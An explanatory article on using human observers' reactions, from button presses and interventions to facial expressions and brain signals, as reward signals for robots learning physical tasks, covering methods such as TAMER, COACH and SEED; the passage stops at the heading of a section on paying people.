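# Human observers' reactions as a reward signal for robots in physical tasks

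## How can a person's reaction serve as a reward for a robot?

A robot can learn from the reactions of observers, the people who watch it work. Their reactions supply its reward, a number that the robot receives for what it did and tries to maximise over time. These reactions range from deliberate ones, such as pressing a button or taking over the controls, to a laugh, a frown or a change in the brain's electrical activity. Researchers use them both to train robots and to measure the robots' performance. The approach draws on reinforcement learning, which is machine learning by trial and error, and on the study of how people and robots interact. It matters most for physical tasks, where programmers often struggle to define good performance in code.

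### Learning from reward

Suppose a robot arm is learning to put cups on a shelf. At each moment it is in some state, which includes the angles of its joints, the position of the cup, and whether the gripper is open. It takes an action, which is a small motor command. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A programmer might set the reward at 1 when a cup stands on the shelf and 0 at every other step. The arm starts with a poor policy, tries different actions, and shifts the policy towards those that brought reward.

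Reward that comes late counts for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks it once for every step of waiting. With γ = 0.95, a cup that reaches the shelf ten steps from now is worth about 0.60 today, and one that needs twenty steps about 0.36, so the arm has a reason to be quick. The value of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward that the arm can expect if it starts there and follows its current policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the same expectation if the arm first takes one particular action a and follows its policy afterwards. The difference between them is the advantage:

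A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes the advantage of an action as its gain over the average action in that state. For example, a gripper might hover over a mug, with a current policy that grasps the rim half the time and the handle the other half. If the expected total reward is 0.7 after a rim grasp and 0.3 after a handle grasp, the state has a value of 0.5, and the two grasps have advantages of +0.2 and −0.2. Neither grasp has produced any reward yet, because the mug is still on the table. An observer who winces at the handle grasp is therefore reacting to something closer to the advantage than to the reward. Turning the wince into a number requires deciding which of these quantities it represents.

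### Why the reward is hard to program

To reward a robot for putting a cup on a shelf, a person or a device has to detect that the cup is there. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) built a low-cost arm that moves a cube into a tray and back again, with a camera to detect success. They had to correct the detector three times. Seen at an angle, a cube resting in the tray had its centre outside the tray's outline, so they used the point where the cube touches the surface instead. A cube in mid-air could appear to be in the tray, so they required it to stay almost still for 15 video frames. The arm also hid the tray at the moment of release, so they added a rule about where the gripper was when it opened. These corrections were for one cube and one tray, and the detector checks only whether the cube arrived. A similar check for a cup would miss a chip in the cup or a swing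 of the arm that made people step back.

Trials are also slow, and they wear out the machine. In the cube arm's first ten-minute session, six of 11 attempts succeeded. Successful attempts took 18 to 40 seconds, any attempt could last up to about 48 seconds, and failures took 56 per cent of the time the arm spent executing its policies. Telrandhe and Sharma also log how far the joints travel, as a proxy for motor wear. In *The Open Ant*, by Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), a four-legged robot learned to walk in about an hour of physical practice, which is fast. Its reward was the distance it covered in the required direction, and even this simple measure required an overhead camera to track markers on the robot.

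A reward given only on success is also hard to learn from, because a robot arm that has never shelved a cup has never received a reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), such sparse or delayed rewards severely hinder exploration on real robots, and the usual remedies require careful engineering or laborious demonstrations.

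Engineers can also use a learned model instead of a person to judge the robot. In *Robometer* (2026), a task counts as done once the model's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. Until then, the reward at each step is −1 plus the model's reward estimate, which is between 0 and 1. Such models can misjudge what a robot is doing. In cluttered scenes, RoboReward, another model in the same work, often gave the highest score when the robot was handling something other than the target bowl.

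A person standing beside the arm would rarely make that mistake. Observers also react well before the cup reaches the shelf, so their reactions can fill the long gaps in a sparse reward. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), a simulated arm that learned from decoded brain responses did about as well as one trained with a dense reward.

### Five kinds of signal

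*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies human feedback along nine dimensions, including whether the person means to teach, whether the feedback is unprompted, and whether it refers to a single step or a whole performance. For feedback from people watching a robot, five broader categories are enough. They differ most in how much effort they require from the observer and how soon the feedback comes.

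Evaluative feedback is a deliberate signal of approval or disapproval that a person gives while the robot acts, such as a button press or a spoken "good". An early method called TAMER learns from such signals. The feedback comes quickly, but the person has to pay attention throughout. A system that uses the feedback directly as reward needs it immediately, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives waiting for the person as a reason learning slows down.

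Observers can wait until an attempt is over and then rate it, or compare two attempts and judge which was better. This means watching one or two whole attempts, but the observer can do so later from video while the robot does other work. The feedback is coarse, because a single rating has to cover a whole attempt, which for the cube arm can contain 800 control steps.

Intervening, by stopping the robot or taking over its controls, requires more of the observer, who has to stand ready and know how to steer. But it can show the robot what to do instead. Interventions also tend to come late. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot through three handling tasks. They found that people took over after progress had stalled or reversed for a while, and that a single bad action did not predict a takeover well. The corrections were often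 worse than what a well-trained policy would have done.

Implicit reactions that can be seen or heard, such as frowns and laughs, aren't meant as instruction and take the observer no effort. They can also be very fast. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022) had a robot arm drop a box of pasta in front of people who believed they had programmed it. Their faces began to change half a second later on average, and the reaction lasted almost 12 seconds.

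Bodily signals need no deliberate act either, but the observer has to wear equipment. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up an error-related potential, a brief and easily disturbed change in the brain's electrical activity shortly after a person sees or makes an error. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, instead measured blood flow in the front of the brain, using a headband that shines infrared light into it. This signal is less disturbed by movement but lags the event by five to seven seconds. They recorded 25 people with two simple games and a simulated robot arm. Their classifiers told good behaviour from poor with an average F1 score of 67 per cent (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, with 100 as perfect), and did better after some calibration to the individual wearer.

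### Training and evaluation

A person's reaction can be used to train a robot's policy or only to evaluate it. In training, a frown at how a robot arm grasped one cup changes how it grasps the next, whereas evaluation scores the policy without changing it. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a reaction mapping, a trained model that turns a recorded reaction into an estimate of reward. They used it both to improve a game-playing agent live and to rank a robot arm's performances.

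Observers' reactions are easier to use for evaluating a robot than for training it. Someone comparing this week's policy with last week's can average over many observers and attempts, and a frown that comes ten seconds late will often still fall within the right attempt. Training requires matching the reaction to the specific command that should change. A misread reaction makes an evaluation inaccurate, whereas in training the robot learns from the error and repeats the resulting behavior for as long as it is rewarded.

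Ratings that people gave to evaluate a robot arm can later become its training signal. Engineers store the ratings and use them to train a reward model, which scores new behaviour in the humans' place. The arm then learns from those scores.

### Reactions as evidence of a hidden reward

The standard justification for translating a reaction such as a frown into a number assumes that the observer has their own reward function, which the robot cannot see. This function might, for example, give some weight to speed and noise, and a good deal to breakage. Each reaction is imperfect evidence about the function, which the robot has to infer and then maximise.

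Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, gave this idea a general form. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice c from a set of options C. A function ψ translates each option into a behaviour of the robot, and people choose options with higher reward more often, though not always:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))), summing over every option c′ in C

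The number β represents the person's reliability. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at high β they almost always choose the best option. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the reward function r after each choice.

Suppose the arm considers it equally likely that its observer cares only about cups standing upright or only about speed. The observer watches a slow attempt that leaves the cup upright and a fast one that leaves it on its side, and prefers the slow one. Under each hypothesis, the better attempt is worth 1 and the other 0. If β, the observer's assumed reliability, is 1, an observer who cares about uprightness makes this choice 73 per cent of the time and one who cares about speed 27 per cent, so the arm's belief in uprightness rises from 50 to 73 per cent. A second identical choice raises it to 88 per cent. If β were 3, the first choice alone would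 raise it to 95 per cent. Overestimating the observer's reliability therefore makes the arm too confident after only a few choices.

Other signals take more interpretation. An observer can either press the stop button or do nothing. Jeon and colleagues interpret "stop" as the robot freezing in place for the rest of the attempt, so the robot can infer that freezing was better than what it was about to do. For approval and disapproval, they rely on evidence that people judge a robot against their expectations. Approval then implies that the robot's attempt was better than the one the person expected, and disapproval implies that it was worse. Someone who expected a breakage might approve of clumsy shelving, then disapprove of the same shelving a week later after getting used to better work.

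This scheme's main weakness is that researchers often have to guess the set of options the observer is choosing from. If the observer pressed stop because the phone rang, the arm will still treat the stop as strong evidence about the cups. Frowns fit the scheme worst, because people don't choose to frown in order to improve the robot's shelving. Cui and colleagues don't assume that the observer chooses a reaction. They assume only that each reaction has some probability given what the robot did and what the observer privately values, and they train a model to learn the connection from recordings.

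Multiplying the probabilities of several signals is a simple way to combine them, but it assumes that the signals are independent once the reward is known. People who watch together break this assumption because they react to one another. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and filmed the customers. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, they describe reactions spreading through groups. If a robot arm counted five laughs at one joke as five independent signals, its reward estimate would be far too confident.

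### Delay, ambiguity and irrelevance

Metz and colleagues describe converting feedback into reward as a translation that produces a target, which is the stretch of behaviour the feedback refers to, and a value for that behaviour. Delay makes the target hard to identify and ambiguity makes its value hard to determine, while irrelevant feedback has no target.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier action a reaction refers to. The cube arm executes about 17 control steps a second, so even the half-second reaction to the dropped pasta box would come some eight steps after its cause, and the blood-flow signal around a hundred. The coffee robot's customers in the hallway took 18.81 seconds on average to react to an error. At the cube arm's pace, that is over 300 steps, enough for a whole successful attempt, and a frown might refer to the previous cup. The hallway delays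 were longer than the laboratory ones partly because the clock started when a customer could first have noticed the error, rather than when the coders were certain of it. The variation in delays is a worse problem. The hallway delays had a standard deviation of 36.56 seconds, so subtracting a fixed lag would not help much. Considering only earlier actions is also not enough. When Stiber, Taylor and Huang tested errors that unfold gradually, such as a pipe moving toward the wrong bin, some people reacted before the error was complete.

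Smiles are the clearest example of an ambiguous reaction. Customers smiled at 60 per cent of the coffee robot's errors, and they smiled outside errors in 62 per cent of all interactions. The first figure is a share of errors and the second a share of interactions, so they are not directly comparable, but a system that treated smiles as approval would have rewarded many errors. Frowns can also mislead. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration* (2016), one participant frowned, sighed, closed their eyes, glanced away and frowned again, and then confirmed that the robot had done the task correctly. Three others barely reacted even to mistakes they had identified.

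The hallway customers spoke 732 sentences, only 52 per cent of which concerned the robot or its task. Groups produced about four irrelevant sentences a minute, while people on their own produced one every ten minutes. Silence is also hard to interpret. Metz and colleagues suggest that where people can comment whenever they like, a designer may take the absence of feedback as tacit agreement. But customers were on their phones at some point in 38 per cent of the coffee robot's interactions, so silence may instead mean that they weren't paying attention. A button press mostly avoids these problems because the person means it for the robot, but it still comes late and depends on what the person expected.

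## How does a robot learn from a person who marks its actions good or bad?

TAMER, a method from 2009, mainly addresses the delay between a robot's action and the observer's button press. COACH, from 2017, addresses how feedback changes as the robot improves. Researchers have used each method to teach a wheeled robot simple behaviours, with training times ranging from under two minutes to about forty, but in both studies one of the researchers gave the feedback.

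### Predicting the observer's approval

TAMER stands for "training an agent manually via evaluative reinforcement". Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, suppose that the observer has a function H(s, a), which gives the feedback they would give to action a in state s. The robot has no access to H. It receives only occasional presses, typically worth +1 or −1, and fits a model Ĥ to them by regression, the same technique that would predict the price of a house from its floor area. In each state it then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback:

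a = argmax Ĥ(s, a′), over every available action a′

At each step, the program collects any feedback given since the last step, compares the amount with the model's prediction, and adjusts the model to shrink the difference. Then it reads the new state and picks an action. If the observer pressed nothing, the program leaves the model unchanged, because the observer may have looked away, or may have been satisfied and stopped teaching. Any signal that a program can turn into a number could replace the press, even a prediction based on the observer's face.

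The robot ignores future feedback when it chooses an action, so in effect the discount factor γ is 0. Knox and Stone's reason is that the observer has already looked ahead. If someone scolds a gripper for reaching towards a mug's handle because the mug is likely to slip later, the press already includes that judgement. Adding up future presses can also lead the robot into loops. An arm that earns praise for lifting a cup could collect more by putting the cup down and lifting it again. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), which introduced COACH, cites earlier research in which treating feedback as ordinary reward often produced such loops. The drawback of γ = 0 is that the observer has to teach the right action in every kind of situation. If the observer praised the arm only when the cup reached the shelf, the arm would learn only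 about its last movement.

TAMER also doesn't explore at random. If the observer marks an action bad often enough, the robot predicts worse feedback for that action than for some alternative, and tries the alternative. This fails when the observer doesn't know that a better action exists.

Knox and Stone first tried the method on simulated tasks. Nine people trained programs to play Tetris, and by the third game the programs cleared about 66 lines on average. The autonomous learning methods they were compared with cleared at most five by then, although the best reached more than 580,000 after 3,000 games. For a physical robot, it is reasonable to accept lower final performance in exchange for faster early learning. The observer's skill doesn't limit the program's either, since Zhang and colleagues report that programs trained with a later version of TAMER outplayed their trainers.

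### Dividing a press among recent actions

When each step lasts several seconds, an observer can respond to every one. At several steps a second, they can't, and TAMER divides each press among the recent steps. The designer chooses a probability density f(x) for the delay x between an action and the press that it provokes. A step's credit is the probability that the observer meant that step:

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = time since the step ended to x = time since it began

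Suppose a robot arm takes a step every 0.3 seconds, and the observer presses "good" 1.0 second after the start. The observer's reaction delay is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, so the observer must be reacting to something that happened between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds after the start, a window of 0.6 seconds. The first step, from 0 to 0.3 seconds, overlaps that window by 0.1 seconds, so it gets 0.1/0.6, or 1/6, of the credit. The table shows the credit for the other steps, and what happens if the observer presses again at 1.2 seconds.

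| Step | Credit from the press at 1.0 s | Credit from the press at 1.2 s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 s | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 s | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 s | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| 0.9 to 1.2 s | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The step that began at 0.9 seconds gets no credit from the earlier press, because nobody could have reacted to it so quickly. In the version of TAMER that later ran on a physical robot, each step becomes one training example for the regression, labelled with the total credit it received. Several quick presses therefore add up to a strong signal, so an observer with a single "good" button can express degrees of approval.

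Knox and Stone accept that a press won't always refer to a single step, but they expect little harm because the credit falls on neighbouring steps anyway. Their assumption that delays are short is a stronger one. It suits someone who is watching and ready to press the button, but not the coffee robot's customers, who reacted far more slowly.

### Teaching a physical robot

Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, ran TAMER on Nexi, a wheeled social robot at MIT. Knox did all the training himself. He moved an object around the floor and held a presentation remote with one button for +1 and another for −1. Nexi's state was its distance and angle to the object, measured by a motion-capture system. It could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. Knox could stop the robot with a further button if it was about to hit something.

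The model predicted the feedback for an action by averaging the labels from the most similar past situations in which Nexi had taken that action. With 100 examples it used the ten most similar, so one mistaken press had little influence. It also shrank the contribution of less similar situations towards zero, so that a few early negative labels wouldn't permanently stop Nexi from choosing an action.

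Knox taught five behaviours by changing only his feedback and the way he moved the object.

| Behaviour | What Nexi learned to do | Active training (minutes) | Whole session (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Approach the object and stop just before it | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach and stop about two feet away | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | Turn until it faces the opposite direction | 5.9 | 7.9 |
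| Toy tantrum | Turn from side to side unless the object is close in front | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Magnetic control | Move away when the object comes up behind | 7.3 | 16.4 |

The first behaviour took by far the longest to teach, but it isn't necessarily the hardest. By the time Knox taught the others, he had a better teaching strategy, half a day's more practice and an improved set-up. In between, training had stopped working, and the University of Texas at Austin's *Videos of Nexi being trained with TAMER* lists three failed attempts at magnetic control before the next success.

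Nearly all the failures came from a mismatch between what Knox saw and what Nexi's software registered. Most often, the object had left the cameras' range and the software kept using its last known position, so Knox was judging Nexi's response to an object in one place while the model recorded the object in another. An audible alarm solved this. Nexi also needed time to accelerate, so a turn began in the software before anyone could see it. Knox and colleagues lengthened the steps to 2.5 seconds for turns and 1.5 seconds for all other actions, so that each action would be visible long enough to judge.

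Simulations rarely have either problem. A robot in a kitchen is likely to have both, because its cameras will lose sight of things that the observer can still see. Knox and colleagues point to a related experiment in which some people steered a robot with a full video feed and others saw only what its sensors detected. The second group did the task worse, but the robot learned more from them.

### The same action can earn praise or blame

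TAMER's regression works best if people always give the same feedback for the same action in the same state. Knox and Stone suspected that they don't, because people probably raise their standards as the robot improves. Others had noticed that observers give less feedback as training goes on, but tiredness could also explain that.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested the idea with online participants who trained a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. After each step, participants moved a slider between −50 and +50, labeled from a mild electric shock to treats. The experimenters had programmed every step in advance. For the first two rounds, one group saw a bad dog that walked straight across the green squares, a second saw a passable dog that took a detour around them, and a third saw a good dog that took the shortest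 route that avoided them. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

The opening step of that round was therefore the same for everyone, but the feedback depended on how the dog had behaved before. Participants whose dog had been bad saw an improvement and praised the step mildly, giving it +9.8 on average. The others punished it, with an average of −18.3 from those whose dog had been passable and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good.

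MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that the advantage is a good model of human feedback, but their results fit this only roughly. A passable dog that repeats its usual detour is doing exactly as well as its policy, so the step has an advantage of 0, yet participants punished it. Participants who saw a good dog get worse were no harsher, and the two groups did not differ significantly. Participants seem to have compared the dog partly with its own record and partly with the ideal route in their instructions.

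### Feedback in place of the advantage

If feedback behaves like an advantage, it should fade as the robot learns. The rim grasp on the mug has an expected total reward of 0.7, against 0.3 for the handle. When the gripper chooses each grasp half the time, the rim grasp has an advantage of +0.2. Once it chooses the rim 90 per cent of the time, the value of the state has risen to 0.66 and the advantage has shrunk to +0.04. When it always chooses the rim, the advantage is 0.

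Feedback on the same action can also change sign as the robot learns. Suppose the gripper could also hold the mug around its body, for an expected total of 0.5. While the gripper nearly always grabs the handle, the body grasp has an advantage of +0.2. After it has settled on the rim, the same grasp has an advantage of −0.2. Animal trainers use this pattern deliberately when they reward a rough approximation at first and withhold the reward later.

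COACH, short for "convergent actor-critic by humans", uses feedback of this kind directly. It belongs to a family of methods that normally train two models: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates how much better or worse things went than expected. In COACH the observer takes over the critic's job. The policy π depends on a set of adjustable numbers θ, and after feedback f on action a in state s, these change by

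Δθ = α · f · ∇θ π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here α is the step size, and ∇θ π(s, a) is the direction in which θ must move to make the action more likely. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, and negative feedback moves it in the opposite direction. Dividing by π(s, a), the action's current probability, compensates for frequent actions receiving more feedback. If the person gives no feedback, f = 0 and θ stays the same.

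A gripper with one adjustable number θ might choose the rim grasp with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). With α = 1, a single +1 raises that probability from 50 to 62 per cent, but the same signal at 90 per cent raises it only to 91. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) predict in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* that these shrinking updates would make a policy hard to correct once it has settled, especially if the robot also learns from a programmed reward, though they didn't test this. In the example, a gripper that chose the rim 99 per cent of the time would need about a hundred −1 signals to return to even odds.

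### Fading praise on a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They used a variant of the formula that adjusts the robot's preference for each action directly, which avoids much of the damping. The robot chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds, and a co-author trained it with a Nintendo Wii controller that could send feedback of −1, +1 or +4.

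The robot makes 30 decisions a second, so each button press has to cover many actions. COACH keeps a running record of what the robot did, called an eligibility trace, in which older actions count for less. It also shifts each press back by six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, to allow for the person's reaction time. For presses of +1 and −1, an action's weight in the trace halved roughly every 0.45 seconds. For +4, it took almost four minutes to halve, so this button reinforced practically everything the robot had done in the session.

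The co-author taught five behaviours with a pink ball and a cylinder, each in under two minutes, including testing. The robot learned to follow the ball, to hide from it, and to approach it from afar but back away when close. For the fourth behaviour, the co-author taught the robot to approach the ball and then turn away, and did the same with the cylinder. With both objects present, the robot went back and forth between them. For the fifth, driving to the cylinder, the co-author used the ball as a lure and gave a +4 on arrival, after which the robot went there without the ball.

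With TAMER, the robot learned the three simple behaviours but not the two composite ones, and it tended to forget what it had learned earlier. Part of this was predictable, since TAMER cannot reinforce a long stretch of behaviour. The comparison was also informal, with no success rates, and the trainer deliberately gave less praise over time, which suits COACH but not TAMER.

One failure does isolate the cause. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to teach the TurtleBot to stay still when it saw the ball, rewarding it with a burst of rapid presses, and to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When the robot saw both, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded this with a single press, and the robot drove off.

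TAMER treats each press as a measurement of how much feedback an action deserves. If an earlier burst of praise taught the model to predict 5 for staying, and it predicts 3 for moving forward, a single press worth 1 is evidence that 5 was too high. If the estimate for staying drops to 2.5, the robot moves forward, even though the observer has just praised it for staying. In COACH, a press of +1 makes staying more likely, regardless of the observer's earlier feedback. An observer using TAMER could prevent the problem by praising equally strongly every time, but they would have to know to do this and keep it up.

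### What the proofs cover

MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH's basic formula converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback equals the action value or the advantage. Real observers may give something else. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, examine three possibilities:

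- Reward feedback rates only the immediate result of the action: f = R(s, a).
- Policy feedback is 1 if the action is the one that the observer would have chosen, and 0 otherwise.
- Advantage feedback compares the action with the robot's current policy: f = A(s, a).

They find that COACH with its eligibility trace can settle on a poor policy under reward or policy feedback, because it ignores the discount factor, γ. In their example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 immediately. Left is better only if 4 + 10γ is more than 10, which requires γ to be above 0.6. COACH always goes left because it behaves as though γ were 1. They expect it to converge properly under advantage feedback.

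Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γ^t and does not let the trace decay during an attempt. They prove that it converges under all three kinds of feedback. Since the trace keeps every earlier action, each action gets credit for all the feedback that follows it. Under reward feedback, the discounted sum of that feedback gives the action value. Under advantage feedback, only the action's own advantage remains on average, because a policy's actions are on average exactly as good as the policy, so later advantages cancel out. Under policy feedback, the robot gets the highest total feedback by matching the observer's choice every time, so the best policy is the one the observer had in mind.

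"Converges" here means only that the algorithm reaches a local optimum or a saddle point, where learning can also stall. The proofs require consistent feedback with no delay, and the proof for policy feedback also assumes that the algorithm gets close to the best policy. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, E-COACH did well with all three kinds of feedback, while TAMER did badly with reward feedback and had difficulty with advantage feedback. Neither the proofs nor the simulations cover an observer who mixes the kinds, as the virtual dog's trainers seem to have done.

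A method called Advise, which Zhang and colleagues describe, suits policy feedback particularly well. It counts the marks for each action as votes. If an observer has marked an action right Δ times more often than wrong, and each mark is correct with probability C, the probability that the action is right is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, a single net vote gives 80 per cent and three give over 98 per cent. Fading praise does no harm here, because a late positive vote still counts in the action's favour. But if the observer praises a partly good action early and punishes it later, the votes cancel out.

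Designers can influence the kind of feedback people give, but they can't simply choose it. Zhang and colleagues report that some people reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, while others mainly punish, and that experience of training pets can affect which they do. In one study, telling people how the program would interpret silence changed what they meant by it.

### Longer tasks with a robot arm

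Nexi had four actions and the TurtleBot five, but a robot arm moves through continuous space, and one household task can take thousands of motor commands. *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback* (Hiranaka, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) makes such tasks manageable by giving the arm ready-made skills, such as picking up, placing and pushing. Its method, SEED, learns which skill to use and where to apply it. A red dot on a camera image shows the proposed position, and the observer presses a key for good or bad before the arm moves. For example, the observer can reject a proposal to pick up a broom far from its handle. The method also removes the delay problem, because each key press applies to one specific proposal.

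Hiranaka and colleagues tested SEED on a physical arm with three tasks: sweeping a toy into a dustpan, putting a toy in a drawer and closing it, and cooking a hot dog. The hot dog task involved moving a skillet to a stove, a sausage to the skillet, and the sausage to a bun. One person trained the arm twice on each task. With the same amount of feedback, SEED learned all three tasks and TAMER never completed any of them, even though the researchers had adapted TAMER to continuous movement and added a reward for finishing the task.

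Much of the difference comes from the skills. One skill takes about 100 motor commands, and the observer using TAMER had to judge each command individually. At one press per decision, 250 presses would cover 250 skills with SEED but only two or three skills' worth of movement with TAMER. Feedback also made a clear difference. Hiranaka and colleagues ran another system that had the same skills but learned from programmed rewards, and gave it only the first part of the hot dog task, picking up the skillet. Within 250 choices of skill, SEED succeeded nine times on average and the other system once.

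Judging proposals in advance also made training safer. In the sweeping task, 1.11 per cent of SEED's decisions led to a safety violation, meaning someone had to press the emergency stop or reset the scene by hand, compared with 8.50 per cent for the system without human feedback. TAMER's rate was 0.25 per cent, but each of its decisions was a single motor command, so it had about one violation for every four skills' worth of movement.

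### Live feedback since SEED

The evidence that physical robots can learn from live good-or-bad feedback is strongest when the robot can already do a few actions competently and has to learn when to use them. More recent research tends to combine the feedback with other signals or reduce the time a person spends giving it.

In *GUIDE* (2024), a person rates every decision on a continuous scale. According to *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), the scale runs from −1 to 1, and the ratings are added to a sparse reward for the outcome of the task. A neural network learns to predict the ratings and eventually takes over from the person, which saves a lot of watching. But people's standards change as the robot improves, and the network can't adjust to those changes after it takes over.

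For robot hands, the survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) finds promise in combining feedback with corrections. An expert who has shown the hand what to do can mark harmful examples "bad" to remove them from the training data. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) tries to help novices teach better, using an interface where they practise assigning rewards, compare their choices with the ideal value, shown as a blue bar, and face greater difficulty in stages. Hiranaka and colleagues give some reason to expect this to help. Their robot arm learned much better in the second round of training than in the first, which they attribute to the person having learned to give better feedback.

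Most of the evidence still comes from small experiments. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reviewed 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 in which real participants helped train robots for work alongside people. They class ten of these as pilot studies, with fewer than 25 participants each. Robots generally learned a workable policy first, often in simulation, and people then refined it. Coroiu and colleagues also ran a virtual reality experiment on how a robot should move around people. Some participants gave feedback whenever they liked, as with TAMER and COACH, and others only when the system prompted them. The unprompted feedback was a better indicator of how safe people felt.

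## Can a robot read its reward from an observer's face?

Programs have learned from people's faces, but hardly ever on a physical robot. In 2018, a small car learned to drive through a maze partly from its observer's expressions. Two years later, the EMPATHIC system of Cui and colleagues used faces to train only its game-playing agent, not its robot arm. Later examples of a robot learning a physical task from live faces are hard to find. European Union law now also forbids much of what such a robot would do in a workplace.

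### A fixed table from emotion to reward

In the simplest approach, a program recognises an emotion on the observer's face, looks up its value in a table and passes the number to a learning method such as TAMER. Early systems needed help recognising emotions. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes one by Joost Broekens that relied on nine stickers on the observer's face.

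*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) used no stickers. The observer watched a small wheeled robot in a physical maze while a neural network sorted camera images of the observer into eight categories. Happiness counted as +1, and anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness each counted as −1.

The robot learned two models and kept them separate. Q̂ estimated the total reward from the maze itself, and Ĥ, as in TAMER, predicted the observer's feedback. In each state it took the action with the highest weighted sum:

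a = argmax [α_q · Q̂(s, a′) + α_h · Ĥ(s, a′)], over every available action a′

Both weights start at 1, but α_h shrinks by 0.01% at every step, halving about every 6,900 steps. The face therefore guides early exploration, and the maze's own reward gradually takes over. In simulations where a program simulated the observer, Arakawa and colleagues also tried adding the feedback to the maze's reward. This sped up learning when the feedback was immediate, but not when it was a step or two late. With separate models, the agent coped with the delay and kept improving after the simulated observer had left.

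The network got the sign of the physical car's feedback wrong about 15 per cent of the time, but Arakawa and colleagues report that the car still learned well. That is plausible if the errors are random, because an action that deserves +1 would then average +0.7 and one that deserves −1 would average −0.7, so the robot would still prefer the good action. Consistent errors are more harmful, since an observer who smiled in exasperation every time the car hit the same wall would teach it to hit the wall. The car was only a demonstration, with a video but no figures on its learning, so nobody can tell how much the facial feedback contributed.

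### Predicting button presses

Researchers can learn the table from people's button presses and facial expressions instead of writing it by hand. Li and colleagues did this at a science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 spent up to 15 minutes teaching a TAMER agent to play a version of Super Mario. The visitors pressed one key for good and another for bad while a camera filmed them. Only the key presses trained the agent. Li and colleagues excluded some participants, including those who had pressed at random or misunderstood the task, which left 498. Participants pressed the keys much less often after the early part of training, which is a good reason to want a signal that takes no effort.

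A neural network then classified each press as positive or negative, using video from one second before the press to one second after. Li and colleagues tested it only on people who were not in its training data. Guessing would be right about half the time. The network was right 66 per cent of the time for people who had simply been playing trainer, and 70 per cent for those who believed that their expressions would also train the agent. A leaderboard showing how relatives and friends in the room were doing raised accuracy to 73 per cent alone and to 78 per cent when combined with that belief.

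People who thought their expressions counted exaggerated them, so part of the 78 per cent accuracy comes from posing. A posed smile is evaluative feedback, much like a button press. If errors are random and turn +1 into −1, a reward of +1 averages 0.56 at 78 per cent accuracy and 0.32 at 66 per cent, so the robot needs many more reactions to learn the same thing.

Li and colleagues next replaced every recorded press with the network's prediction and trained the agent again on the recordings. In three of the four groups, the agent did only a little better than with random feedback. In the group with both the leaderboard and the posing, it scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 if the network had read the sign of every press correctly. Scores fell partway through, when many visitors began teaching Mario fancier moves. Agents trained on the original presses, where several in a row add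 up to stronger feedback, recovered, but agents trained only on the signs did not, even when every sign was correct.

The replay was also easier than live learning in one respect, because the recorded presses marked when the program should look at the face. Without them, a robot has to distinguish smiles about its work from other smiles. This is part of why Li and colleagues did not run a live test.

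### Paying people to care

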